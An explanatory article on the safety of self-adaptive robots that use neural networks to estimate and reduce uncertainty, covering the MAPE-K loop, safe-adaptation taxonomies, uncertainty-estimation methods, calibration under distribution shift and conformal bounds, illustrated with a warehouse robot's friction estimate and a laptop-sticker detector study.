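# Safety of robots that use deep learning to reduce uncertainty while they adapt

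## What a self-adaptive robot is and where its uncertainty lies

A self-adaptive robot has software that changes its own behaviour, settings or models during operation, in response to changes in the robot or its surroundings. For example, a delivery robot might switch camera settings when the weather turns, and a ship's control software might relearn how the vessel moves after a change to its hull. A robot can be autonomous without being self-adaptive. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) gives the example of a parcel robot that finds its own way along the pavement with one fixed configuration. Designers want adaptation because nobody can list in advance every floor, load and lighting condition that a robot will meet. But an adapting robot acts on estimates of its situation, and a wrong estimate can make the adaptation itself cause an accident.

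*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, 2025) uses the textbook definition of a self-adaptive system by the computer scientist Danny Weyns. Seen from outside, the system reaches its goals despite change and uncertainty, with little or no human help. Inside, it consists of a managed system, which does the work of driving, gripping or steering, and a managing system, a feedback loop that monitors the managed system and its environment and alters the managed system when necessary.

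A hypothetical warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s across a floor whose friction may have changed since yesterday. The friction coefficient μ limits braking to a deceleration of μg, where g is 9.81 m/s², so (ignoring reaction time) the robot needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop. That is 0.51 m at μ = 0.4, say on dry concrete, and 1.02 m at μ = 0.2, under a film of water. The robot has no sensor that measures μ directly, so a neural network estimates it from wheel and camera data, which together show how far the wheels slip. Because stopping distance is inversely proportional to μ, the same error in μ matters more on slippery floors. If the estimate is 0.05 too high, the robot underestimates its stopping distance by 7 cm when the true value is 0.35, and by 34 cm when it is 0.15.

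The estimate becomes part of the robot's environment model, which is everything the software currently stores about the surroundings and how the robot moves in them. Examples are maps, floor friction and the predicted paths of people.

### One change through the MAPE-K loop

The standard design for the managing system comes from work on data centres, whose software had grown so complex that administrators could barely install and tune it. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, proposed pairing each managed element, such as a database or a printer, with an "autonomic manager" that would monitor it, analyse what it found, plan a response and execute it, using a shared store of knowledge. This design is called MAPE-K, for Monitor, Analyse, Plan, Execute and Knowledge. In a data centre, adaptation mostly means moving resources or tuning parameters. A robot also has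 a body, as Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues (2025) stress in *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics*, so a badly chosen setting can cause it to hit someone.

Suppose a scrubbing machine leaves aisle 7 wet. Monitor records the wheel and camera data, and the network's estimate of μ falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Analyse compares the new state with the adaptation goals. One goal is to stop within 0.6 m wherever people walk. The robot now needs 1.02 m, so Analyse generates candidate configurations, called adaptation options in the literature: a lower speed, a detour or a halt. Plan selects one and works out how to reach it from the current configuration. Here it selects a speed cap of 1.4 m/s, which shortens the stopping distance to 0.50 m, and schedules the robot to slow down before it enters the aisle. Execute writes the cap into the motion controller. Some recent designs insert a Legitimate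 step between Plan and Execute to verify the change before it takes effect.

The four steps read from and write to a shared body of knowledge. Hezavehi describes it as a repository of run-time models, which the software keeps current as it runs. For robots, Sartaj and colleagues list past experiences, environmental conditions and the outcomes of earlier actions. In the warehouse it would hold the map with a μ for each aisle, the speed caps, the goals, and a log of how far the robot travelled each time it braked. *ROSA* (2025), a software architecture for self-adapting robots, keeps everything that adaptation needs to know in one central base, and the four components exchange information only through it. This makes components easy to reuse and replace, but it also means that a wrong μ, once stored, reaches every step and stays there until a later measurement contradicts it.

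Some robots do not separate the adaptation loop from their ordinary control software. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) describes a low-cost vehicle that runs the loop inside its control cycle because a separate manager would add too much delay on its modest processor. Without a separate manager, however, safety engineers cannot develop and verify the adaptation logic on its own.

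### Hazards, risk and safe adaptation

Diemert and Weber take their definitions from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. An accident is an unplanned and undesired event that causes a loss of life, health, property or environment, and safety is freedom from accidents. A hazard is a system state that will lead to an accident in the worst-case environment. The warehouse robot is in a hazardous state when it passes a blind corner at 2 m/s on a wet floor with only 0.8 m of clear path, even if nobody steps out. No component is safe on its own. Safety is a property of the robot in its surroundings, since the same speed is harmless in an empty hall.

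Hezavehi defines risk as the effects that uncertainties may have on a system's objectives, weighted by their probability and severity. In her review, she finds that most methods for choosing an adaptation consider its expected benefit, some also consider its cost, and hardly any consider its risk. A planner that ignores risk would score the speed caps for aisle 7 by deliveries per hour and perhaps battery charge, but would not account for the chance that μ is really 0.15.

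Diemert and Weber define a safety-critical self-adaptive system as one that meets both parts of Weyns's definition and whose managed system performs functions that, if performed wrongly or at the wrong time, could contribute to a hazard or accident or fail to mitigate one. They apply the safety condition only to the managed system. A bad plan causes harm through that system, for example through a robot's wheels.

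Their definition of safe adaptation distinguishes adaptation options from adaptation actions. An option is safe if the configuration, once applied, neither puts the managed system into a hazardous state nor helps to put it there. An action, the sequence of steps that applies the option, is safe if no hazard arises from it while it runs. An adaptation is safe only if all its options and actions are safe. For example, the 1.4 m/s cap may be a safe option for aisle 7, but braking hard to reach it in the middle of the wet patch is an unsafe action.

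Diemert and Weber address how to know whether an adaptation is safe with a taxonomy built around the safety argument. A safety argument, also called a safety case or assurance case, is a structured case, with claims, evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Their example is a self-adaptive water heater, which becomes hazardous when the outflow exceeds 90 °C for more than two seconds.

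- Type 0, non-interference. The adaptation does not affect any safety-critical function. In the heater, an independent monitor shuts a valve and cuts the power above 90 °C, whatever the rest of the system has adapted to. Engineers write the safety argument once.
- Type I, static assurance. The adaptation does affect safety-critical functions, but engineers defined every option before deployment and showed each to be safe throughout the operating domain. The heater has ten controller configurations, all of which passed analysis and simulation. Again the argument stays fixed.
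- Type II, constrained assurance. Engineers define the options in advance, but each is safe only under certain conditions, and the managing system adds those conditions to the safety argument when it adapts. The heater starts with a cautious configuration. Once a long run of data shows that the incoming water is fast and colder than 2 °C, it switches to an aggressive one and records the restriction.
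- Type III, dynamic assurance. Nobody can list or check the options in advance, so the managing system assesses each one at run time, with some doubt left over. The heater's controller is now a neural network, and a new version must pass a suite of simulations before it takes over. Afterwards the managing system counts the time that the outflow spends within 5% of the limit, and resets the controller if the count passes a threshold, for example 60 seconds in an hour.

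Diemert and Weber leave learning out of the criteria because they consider its role more important than its presence. A learned component that only picks among options already proven safe can reduce performance but cannot cause a hazard. If every speed cap on the warehouse robot's list is safe on any floor in the building, the adaptation is Type I, and a bad friction estimate only wastes time. If 2 m/s is safe only where μ is at least 0.4, the adaptation is Type II, and the network's estimate is the evidence that the condition holds. If the robot retrains the network on its own data, and the new network changes how it drives, the adaptation is Type III.

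Type II adaptation does not suit a floor that dries and gets wet again very well. Each such adaptation must tighten the operating conditions and never loosen them. Read literally, this means that a robot that has sped up for a dry floor cannot use a Type II adaptation to return to its cautious setting. The return would have to count as safely handling a violated condition. Diemert and Weber have tried the taxonomy only on the heater, and they concede that this is not enough to show that it generalises.

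### Missing knowledge and plain variation

Weyns defines uncertainty as any departure from certain knowledge that may lower confidence in an adaptation decision. This includes epistemic and aleatory uncertainty, which call for different treatment. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more or better data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation that more data cannot remove.

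Uncertainty about whether aisle 7 is wet is epistemic, and a few braking tests would settle it. The variation from one stop to the next, caused by dust, tyre temperature and other factors, is aleatory. A hundred tests would measure that variation more precisely but wouldn't reduce it. If μ ranges from 0.17 to 0.23 across single stops, the stopping distance of a robot that knows the average perfectly can still be anywhere from 0.89 m to 1.20 m. The boundary between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty depends on what the robot can measure. A camera that maps the dust would make part of the variation epistemic.

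A robot can tolerate uncertainty or reduce it. Suppose the friction coefficient μ could be either 0.2 or 0.4. The robot can tolerate this uncertainty by driving at 1.41 m/s everywhere, which is 29% slower than its usual 2 m/s but lets it stop within 0.51 m in either case. Or it can reduce the uncertainty by braking gently on an empty stretch and, if it gets good evidence that μ is 0.4, return to 2 m/s. Uncertainty reduction here means acquiring information or updating a model so that the environment model becomes more accurate. It can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so the robot always needs some safety margin for the rest. It also makes a poor estimate dangerous, where before it would only have made the robot slow, because the robot now relies on the estimate to drive faster with less margin.

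*Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) describes systems that collect data at run time to resolve uncertainties their designers could not foresee, and that degrade gracefully where they have to. In the forward-looking stage of the paper's survey, over 70% of the 51 researchers believed that engineers can build self-adaptive systems to cope with unanticipated change. These respondents were specialists judging their own field, and the survey also lists uncertainty in safety-critical systems as an open problem.

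### Where the uncertainty comes from in real robots

RoboSAPIENS, a European research project coordinated from Aarhus, began in January 2024. According to the EU's project page, CORDIS's *Reliable and safe autonomous robotic software adaptation*, one of its four aims is to advance deep learning so that it actively reduces uncertainty when robots adapt themselves. The others concern open-ended adaptation, safety before, during and after a change, and the trustworthiness of systems that combine deep learning with other software. The project plans demonstrations on four industrial use cases, up to technology readiness level 4, which means validation in a laboratory. According to *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), this work was still unfinished, as the mobile robot from the Spanish maker PAL Robotics had not yet received its adaptation loop.

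*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboULM, a tool built within the project. Engineers use it at the design stage to explore a robot's uncertainties with the help of a large language model and a taxonomy. Sixteen practitioners tried it, four for each use case: a mobile robot, an arm that takes laptops apart, a factory robot that works among people, and a research ship. They rated its usefulness at 3.75 out of 5 on average. Because they were rating the tool, their scores are weak evidence of whether the taxonomy is right or complete.

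The taxonomy rests on an earlier, smaller study. In *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models*, Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models the requirements of four robots and asked eight practitioners, one senior and one junior for each robot, to judge the answers. The practitioners agreed with 63% to 88% of the answers, depending on the robot and the model. All confirmed that the changing environment is a major source of uncertainty. Many knew only their own phase of the work, such as development or operations, and could not confirm the rest.

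Simula's *UncerTax*, the full taxonomy from the Oslo laboratory that led both studies, lists eleven common sources:

| Source | Type | Risk | Spread to other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interaction errors | Aleatory | High | Cascading |
| Environment | Aleatory | High | Cascading |
| Hardware or mechanical failure | Aleatory | High | Cascading |
| Localisation issues | Aleatory | Moderate | Cascading |
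| Sensor noise | Aleatory | Moderate | Isolated |
| Actuator noise | Aleatory | Moderate | Isolated |
| Machine learning components | Epistemic | High | Cascading |
| System integration | Epistemic | High | Cascading |
| Network issues | Epistemic | High | Cascading |
| Frequent software updates | Epistemic | Moderate | Cascading |
| Inaccurate mathematical models or parameters | Epistemic | Moderate | Isolated |

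The list is a useful prompt, but some of its labels are unreliable. It classes the environment as a source of aleatory uncertainty, yet its example of epistemic uncertainty is an incomplete map of the environment. A robot can often correct a localisation error by sighting a known landmark, so localisation uncertainty is at least partly epistemic too. Parameter errors may be "isolated" in some robots, but in the warehouse a wrong μ directly makes the speed cap wrong. An engineer would do better to classify each quantity separately by asking what the robot could do to find it out.

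The table lists machine learning as a high-risk source of uncertainty that spreads, but these robots also use neural networks to try to reduce the other uncertainties, in three ways. A network can estimate a quantity that no sensor measures, such as μ, and is then called a learned estimator. It can also estimate its own error, so if it puts μ at 0.2, give or take 0.05, the planner allows for 1.36 m of stopping distance instead of 1.02 m. Finally, a network can choose what to observe next, for example by comparing whether a short braking test or a closer look at a shiny patch would reduce the uncertainty more.

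All three depend on the network's training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data that engineers used to train or calibrate a network and the data it receives in operation. If a friction network trained on dry and wet concrete receives data from spilled oil, it may output μ = 0.4 with a narrow margin of error. The planner then has no warning that the estimate is wrong and allows the robot to move at 2 m/s.

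## How a neural network estimates its own error

The friction network in the warehouse should supply two numbers, an estimate of μ and a margin of error around it. An ordinary network supplies only the estimate. To get the margin, engineers mostly use one of four methods: adding a variance output, running one network many times with random parts switched off, training several networks and comparing them, or having the network output the amount of evidence behind its answer. The methods differ in how much computation they need and in whether they capture epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge), aleatory uncertainty (random variation) or both. Each produces a score that should be larger where the error is larger, but the score is not a measurement of the error, so engineers have to test whether the two rise together.

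### A variance output

The simplest change is to give the network a second output. From wheel and camera data x it then computes a mean m and a standard deviation s, which together describe a normal distribution (a bell curve) for μ. Training needs examples with a known true friction y. The robot can get one from any full-braking stop, because stopping from speed v within distance d implies y = v²/(2gd). Training then adjusts the network to minimise the negative log-likelihood, which for a normal distribution is, apart from a constant,

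L = ln s + (y − m)²/(2s²).

The fraction penalises errors, but less when s is large. The term ln s penalises a large s, so a network cannot keep L low by always outputting a large s. Across many similar inputs, L is lowest when m is the average of the true values and s² is their average squared distance from m. If stops on a damp floor give values of μ between 0.17 and 0.23, the network learns to output an s of about 0.02 for that floor.

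That scatter is aleatory uncertainty, and the method captures it in a single run of the network (a "forward pass") with almost no extra computation. It does not capture epistemic uncertainty, because nothing in training determines what s should be on a type of floor missing from the training data, such as one covered in spilled oil.

A variance output can also be wrong because of the loss used to train it. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found a faulty loss in the released code of RWM-U, a learned simulator that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. The code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true value. If the distribution has mean m and standard deviation s, and the true value is y, the average penalty is (m − y)² + s², which is lowest at s = 0 however noisy the data are. On synthetic data with known noise,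 the variance output settled at a level 22 times too small. When Singh trained it on the likelihood instead, it came within 2% of the true level. In the released model, s was 1,827 times smaller than the actual error one step ahead. The RWM-U paper had taken the small values as a sign that the environment contains little randomness.

### Monte Carlo dropout

To capture epistemic uncertainty, engineers ask how much the estimate would change if the network had learned something else from the same data. In Bayesian terms, many settings W of the network's weights are compatible with the training data D, and a prediction should average over them:

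p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW.

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, so practical methods try out a handful of settings and compare the outputs.

Monte Carlo dropout gets its settings from a training technique. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally disable it after training. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. The software feeds the same input through the network T times, with a new random selection of units switched off each time, and collects the outputs f₁ to f_T. Their mean m is the estimate, and their variance,

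Σ (f_t − m)² / (T − 1),

measures the epistemic uncertainty.

*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) explains why dropout can be used to estimate uncertainty. Training with dropout and a penalty on large weights approximately fits a simple distribution to p(W | D), and each random selection of units is one draw from that simple distribution. The approximation is rough. The engineer chooses what fraction of units to drop, and a higher fraction tends to spread the outputs further, so the size of the uncertainty score partly reflects that choice.

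Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but it must run that network T times for every estimate. If a pass takes 10 ms, 20 passes in sequence take 200 ms, and a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 0.4 m in that time. *VOLTA* (2026) points out that the basic method also gives a single uncertainty figure, with no separate aleatory part. A variance output in the same network can supply that part.

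### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of M separately trained networks. They share a design and a training set, but start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the premise that the networks converge to the same predictions where they had training data and disagree elsewhere.

*Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026) uses such an ensemble for a quantity close to μ, a robot's traction on the terrain ahead. Each member k outputs its own mean m_k and variance s_k². The estimate m is the average of the means, and the total variance has two parts:

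s² = (1/M) Σ s_k² + (1/M) Σ (m_k − m)².

The average of the members' own variances is the aleatory part. The variance among their means is the epistemic part.

Suppose five networks each predict a friction coefficient with a standard deviation s_k of 0.03. On dry concrete their means are 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42, which gives an epistemic standard deviation of 0.014 and a total of 0.033. On an unfamiliar floor coating their means are 0.15, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.40, which gives an epistemic standard deviation of 0.089 and a total of 0.094. About 90% of the variance on the coating is epistemic, so a few braking tests there could remove most of the variance.

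An ensemble of M networks needs M training runs, memory for all M networks, and M passes per estimate. This hardly matters for the traction predictor, whose members have four layers of 16 or 32 units, but it does for a camera-based detector. Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, call the overhead prohibitive for real-time driving. Lighter variants share most of the network and duplicate only the last layers. Some robot software combines ensembles with dropout. The system in *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) runs three ensemble members with 20 dropout samples each, or 60 passes per estimate.

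### Splitting the uncertainty of a label

A detector that sorts objects into classes outputs a probability p_c for each class c. The usual measure of uncertainty is then the entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. With T dropout passes or ensemble members, which give probabilities p₁ to p_T with average p̄, the entropy of the average splits in two:

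H(p̄) = (1/T) Σ H(p_t) + mutual information.

The left side is the predictive entropy, which measures the total uncertainty. The expected entropy is the average entropy of the single passes and represents the aleatory part. The difference between the two is the mutual information, which measures how much the passes disagree and represents the epistemic part.

A network might have to decide whether a mark on a laptop lid is a sticker or a printed logo. On a blurred image, all 20 passes give each label 50%. On a sharp image of an unfamiliar logo, ten passes give "sticker" 99% and ten give "logo" 99%. Each label averages 50% on both images, so the predictive entropy is 0.69 for both. For the blurred image, the expected entropy is also 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. For the sharp image, the expected entropy is only 0.06 and the mutual information is 0.64. Training on more logos of that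 kind could resolve the disagreement between passes on the sharp image, but it would not help with the blurred one.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible answers in one pass, without sampling. For C classes, it outputs an amount of evidence e_c ≥ 0 for each class. The values α_c = e_c + 1 are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. With S = Σ α_c, the probability of class c is α_c/S and the uncertainty is u = C/S. If the network finds no evidence for "sticker", "logo" or "background", each gets a probability of 1/3 and u is 1. If it finds 27 units of evidence for "sticker" and none for the others, "sticker" gets 93% and u falls to 0.1.

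To estimate a number such as μ, the network outputs four parameters, usually written γ, ν, α and β. The estimate is γ, the aleatory variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is β/(ν(α − 1)). The parameter ν works like a count of the observations behind the estimate, so the epistemic variance shrinks as ν grows. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) builds on this method. Its map stores the terrain's properties and the epistemic uncertainty in separate layers, so engineers can change how cautiously the robot treats unknown ground without retraining the predictor.

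*ELLIPSE* (2026) argues that evidential deep learning is attractive on a moving robot because it estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one pass. However, the evidence is itself an output of the network. Training rewards evidence that fits the training data, but nothing forces the evidence towards zero on a surface missing from that data, such as spilled oil. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proposes one remedy, a fixed upper limit on the evidence that the network can output.

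### Measuring calibration

A planner that sets a robot's speed from a margin of error needs that margin to be the right size. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the estimates are right. When the network estimates a number, engineers check the coverage, which is the fraction of cases in which the true value lies within the stated margin. If errors follow a normal distribution, 68% of true values should lie within one predicted standard deviation of the estimate and 95% within two. If only 40% lie within one, the network's margins are too small.

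For class labels, the common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of correct answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the N predictions fall into bin b. Suppose a detector reports 90% confidence for 60 objects, of which 48 are right, and 60% for another 40, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. The average can hide a dangerous minority. A bin with 2% of the predictions and a gap of 50 points adds only 0.01.

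An uncertainty score ranks errors well if larger scores go with larger errors, even if all the scores are too small or too large. Researchers measure this with a rank correlation, or by discarding the most uncertain predictions first and checking how much the accuracy of the rest improves. Good ranking is enough for deciding which images a person should check, but not for setting a robot's speed, because a margin that is always ten times too small can still rank errors perfectly.

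### What happens under distribution shift

Calibration on familiar data does not carry over to unfamiliar data. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on heavily corrupted versions. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 57.8% and the ECE rose from 0.021 to 0.251. A deep ensemble had almost the same accuracy on the corrupted images, 57.5%, and a somewhat better ECE of 0.206, which is still an average gap of about 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

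Object detectors, which robots use more often, show a similar pattern. Müller and colleagues tested three detectors on ordinary photographs, then on bad-weather images, paintings, cartoons, sketches and tattoos of the same kinds of object. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed objects and false detections. With dropout, the mAP of a detector called Faster R-CNN fell from 0.270 on photographs to 0.168 in bad weather and 0.064 on tattoos, while its entropy rose from 0.796 to 1.101 and 1.569. But its entropy was lower on sketches (1.310) than on hand-made objects (1.505), although it detected sketches less accurately. Another detector, RT-DETR, lost 69% of its mAP on tattoos, but its entropy barely changed.

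Comparisons of these methods give no fixed ranking. A literature summary in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) puts ensembles among the strongest methods under shift and reports that dropout underestimates epistemic uncertainty. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) added several methods to one network that labels every pixel of an image. On familiar street scenes, a lightweight ensemble with ten output sections had the best calibration but ran much more slowly, and the evidential version came last on every measure. Yang and colleagues beat deep ensembles on several measures with a hybrid of dropout and a partly shared ensemble, using a fraction of the computation. They also note that a detector's class confidence does not cover the object's position, so a robot may label a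 pallet correctly but misjudge where its edge is.

Singh's test of RWM-U, a learned simulator of robot dynamics, found that its error estimates ranked predictions well but were too small. RWM-U has five ensemble members and uses their disagreement to penalise actions whose outcomes it predicts poorly. Singh compared this disagreement with the actual errors on ten 20-second recordings of a walking robot. Over forecasts of 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But even one step ahead, the disagreement was 8.3 times smaller than the error, and only 16% of the true values lay within one standard deviation, instead of 68%. At 100 steps, only 4.6% did. The recordings cover one robot and one gait on flat ground, so the disagreement was too small even without new terrain.

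### Why ensemble members can agree on a wrong answer

The output of ensemble member k is the true value plus two errors, m_k = y + b + ε_k, where b is an error all members share and ε_k is the member's own. The spread among the members depends only on the ε_k, since b shifts them all equally. Adding members averages out the ε_k but does not change b.

Suppose the friction coefficient μ on spilled oil is 0.10 and the five friction networks again output 0.38 to 0.42. The spread of their outputs is 0.014, but the error is 0.30. The robot plans to stop within 0.51 m but needs 2.04 m.

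All members can share an error because their training data contain no examples of oil. The inputs can also cause a shared error, because no network can separate oil from polished concrete if the two look the same to the camera. The design can cause one too. If this type of network cannot represent the true relation between wheel slip and friction, all members get it wrong in a similar way.

Sharing layers between members saves computing time but adds to their common error. In RWM-U, each of the five members shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so their predictions can differ only in how they use the output of the shared layers. When Singh trained separate networks instead, the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps improved by a factor of 1.8 on recordings not used in training. Part of this gain may come from the larger total number of parameters, and the spread was still too small.

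RWM-U's members disagree even less in long forecasts, because the released code feeds their average prediction back to all of them at each step. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

Multiplying the spread by a constant does not correct it, because the factor needed grows from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. Using a separate factor for each forecast length brought the released model's coverage within one standard deviation close to 68%, but coverage within two standard deviations at 100 steps was still 84% instead of 95%. Large errors, which are the ones that matter for a robot near people, were more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

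### The laptop-sticker study

The Danish Technological Institute is developing a robot that removes stickers from used laptops for resale. The robot finds the stickers with a camera and a neural network, and it can damage the lid if a detection is wrong. *Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software* (Lu, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a study from the RoboSAPIENS project, tested six of the institute's detectors: Faster R-CNN and its second version, RetinaNet and its second version, SSD300 and SSDLite.

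The institute supplied 150 images, mostly of Lenovo laptops in a relatively sterile setup. To test the detectors on unfamiliar laptops, the researchers generated 150 more images with DALL-E 3 and another 150 with Stable Diffusion 3, varying the laptop brand and the number, size and style of the stickers. They also made ten adversarial versions of each of the 450 images, or 1,500 per set. In these versions, an algorithm adds small changes, hardly visible to people, chosen to make the detector mislabel every object in the image.

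Each detector processed each image 20 times with dropout, at nine dropout rates from 10% to 50%. The researchers added the dropout layers to finished detectors and switched them on only for prediction, although the Bayesian justification assumes training with dropout. A clustering algorithm then grouped the boxes from the 20 passes that belonged to the same object. For each object the researchers calculated three measures for the label and two for the box:

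- the variation ratio, which is the share of passes that differ from the most common label
- the predictive entropy
- the mutual information
- the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of the box's four coordinates
- the predictive surface, which is the average area over which the box's corners move from pass to pass.

On the institute's own images, both versions of Faster R-CNN and of RetinaNet had an mAP close to 1. On both synthetic sets, Faster R-CNN v2 was significantly more accurate than the other detectors, and the researchers recommend it for accuracy. RetinaNet v2 had the lowest uncertainty on four of the five measures in all three sets, tying with Faster R-CNN once, on entropy. The variation ratio was of little use. It stayed below 0.015 for every detector because the passes nearly always gave the same label, even on images where accuracy was poor.

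The Stable Diffusion images gave the most worrying result. At dropout rates below 20%, the two versions of RetinaNet were the least accurate of the six detectors, but they also had the lowest entropy and mutual information. The scoring may have contributed, because a missed sticker has no box and therefore no uncertainty, and the clustering algorithm ignores any object that appears in fewer than three of the 20 passes. A detector that finds only the easy stickers can therefore get a low average uncertainty. Lu and colleagues suggest that the robot's software could use such measures to switch between detectors during operation. On these images, choosing the detector with the lowest entropy would have meant choosing one of the least accurate.

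The researchers calculated robustness scores for accuracy and uncertainty on the adversarial images. The accuracy score is the average mAP over an image and its ten adversarial versions, minus the average change in mAP between them. Faster R-CNN v2 came first on both synthetic sets, and Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet v2 tied for first on the institute's images. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the sum of the average uncertainty and its average change, and RetinaNet v2 came first on all three sets. The uncertainty ranking should be read with caution, because a rise in uncertainty lowers the score even when an attack has made the labels wrong and a useful warning signal should rise. A detector that mislabelled every adversarial image with steady, low uncertainty would get an excellent score. The attack also targeted only the labels, whereas an attacker can target the uncertainty score too.

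Finally, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between mAP and each measure, across all three sets of images and all dropout rates. A useful measure should have a strongly negative correlation, because accuracy should be low where uncertainty is high. The variation ratio had no significant correlation for any detector. The other results were:

| Detector | Entropy | Mutual information | Total variance | Predictive surface |
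|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | −0.312 | −0.277 | −0.476 | −0.461 |
| Faster R-CNN v2 | −0.408 | −0.357 | −0.365 | −0.334 |
| RetinaNet | −0.161 | −0.107 | −0.328 | −0.329 |
| RetinaNet v2 | −0.209 | −0.065 | −0.316 | −0.295 |
| SSD300 | −0.530 | −0.455 | not significant | not significant |
| SSDLite | −0.510 | −0.070 | −0.269 | −0.174 |

The correlations have the expected signs but are weak to moderate. The square of a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. This share is 28% for the entropy of SSD300, the strongest result in the table, and 4% for the entropy of RetinaNet v2. Some of the correlation may come from the dropout rate rather than the images. In the two SSD detectors, a higher dropout rate generally lowered accuracy and raised uncertainty, which would produce a negative correlation on its own.

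These uncertainty scores can help sort images for a person to check, or show which kinds of laptop the training set lacks. They are not enough to decide that the robot can safely scrape, because a low score is weak evidence that a detection is right, and a threshold tuned on one detector does not transfer to another.

### From a score to a bound with stated coverage

Split conformal prediction turns an estimate into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. It works for any network, well calibrated or not, and does not assume a normal distribution, but it needs calibration data that was not used in training.

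For the friction network, the engineers stop training and make 99 calibration stops. For each stop i they record the overestimate r_i = m_i − μ_i, which is the network's estimate minus the true friction worked out from the braking distance. They use overestimates because those are what make a planned stopping distance too short. For a coverage of 1 − α with n stops, they sort the overestimates and take the one at position

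k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 99 stops and 90% coverage, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest overestimate is 0.08. The robot then subtracts 0.08 from every estimate, so an estimate of 0.40 becomes a lower bound of 0.32. At 2 m/s, the calculated stopping distance rises from 0.51 to 0.64 m. The robot has to stop within 0.6 m where people walk, so it must slow to 1.94 m/s there.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the proof, which takes a few lines of counting. The next stop in operation will have its own overestimate, which makes 100 in all. If the 100 values are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, then the new value is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The bound holds if that rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100.

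With 99 calibration stops, the method can give a finite margin only for coverage up to 99%. At 99%, k is 99, so the margin is the largest recorded overestimate and depends on a single stop. At 99.5%, k rounds up to 100, but there is no 100th calibration value. The new stop has a 1 in 100 chance of being the worst, and the other 99 do not show how bad it could be. The method therefore sets the margin to infinity, which leaves no lower bound on friction better than zero. *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series* (2021) states that, in general, a finite bound requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1). Coverage of 99.9% therefore requires at least 999 stops. A failure rate of one in a million requires 999,999, so braking tests cannot be the only source of evidence.

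A constant margin of 0.08 is larger than necessary on familiar floors and may be too small on unfamiliar ones. Engineers can instead rank the ratios r_i/s_i, where s_i is the network's own standard deviation for that stop. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2, the margin is 2s, which is 0.04 where the network outputs s = 0.02 and 0.12 where it outputs 0.06. The 90% coverage holds whichever of the four methods produces s, even if s is useless, but a method that ranks errors well makes the margins wide where errors tend to be large.

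### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over cases. Suppose 90% of the warehouse's stops are on dry floors, where the bound holds 98% of the time, and 10% are on wet floors, where it holds 18% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%, even though the bound fails on most wet-floor stops. Singh saw a milder form of this with a closely related procedure, which rescales the spread of dynamics models separately for each forecast length. Coverage within one standard deviation at 100 steps was 67%, almost on target, when pooled over recordings that the models had not trained on. Only 72 of 180 individual cases were close enough to count as calibrated.

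Engineers can calibrate the error bound separately for wet and dry floors, which gives a guarantee for each. But if only ten of the 99 calibration stops were on wet floors, the highest coverage they can guarantee there with a finite bound is 10/11, or about 91%. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration stops. For any one set of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

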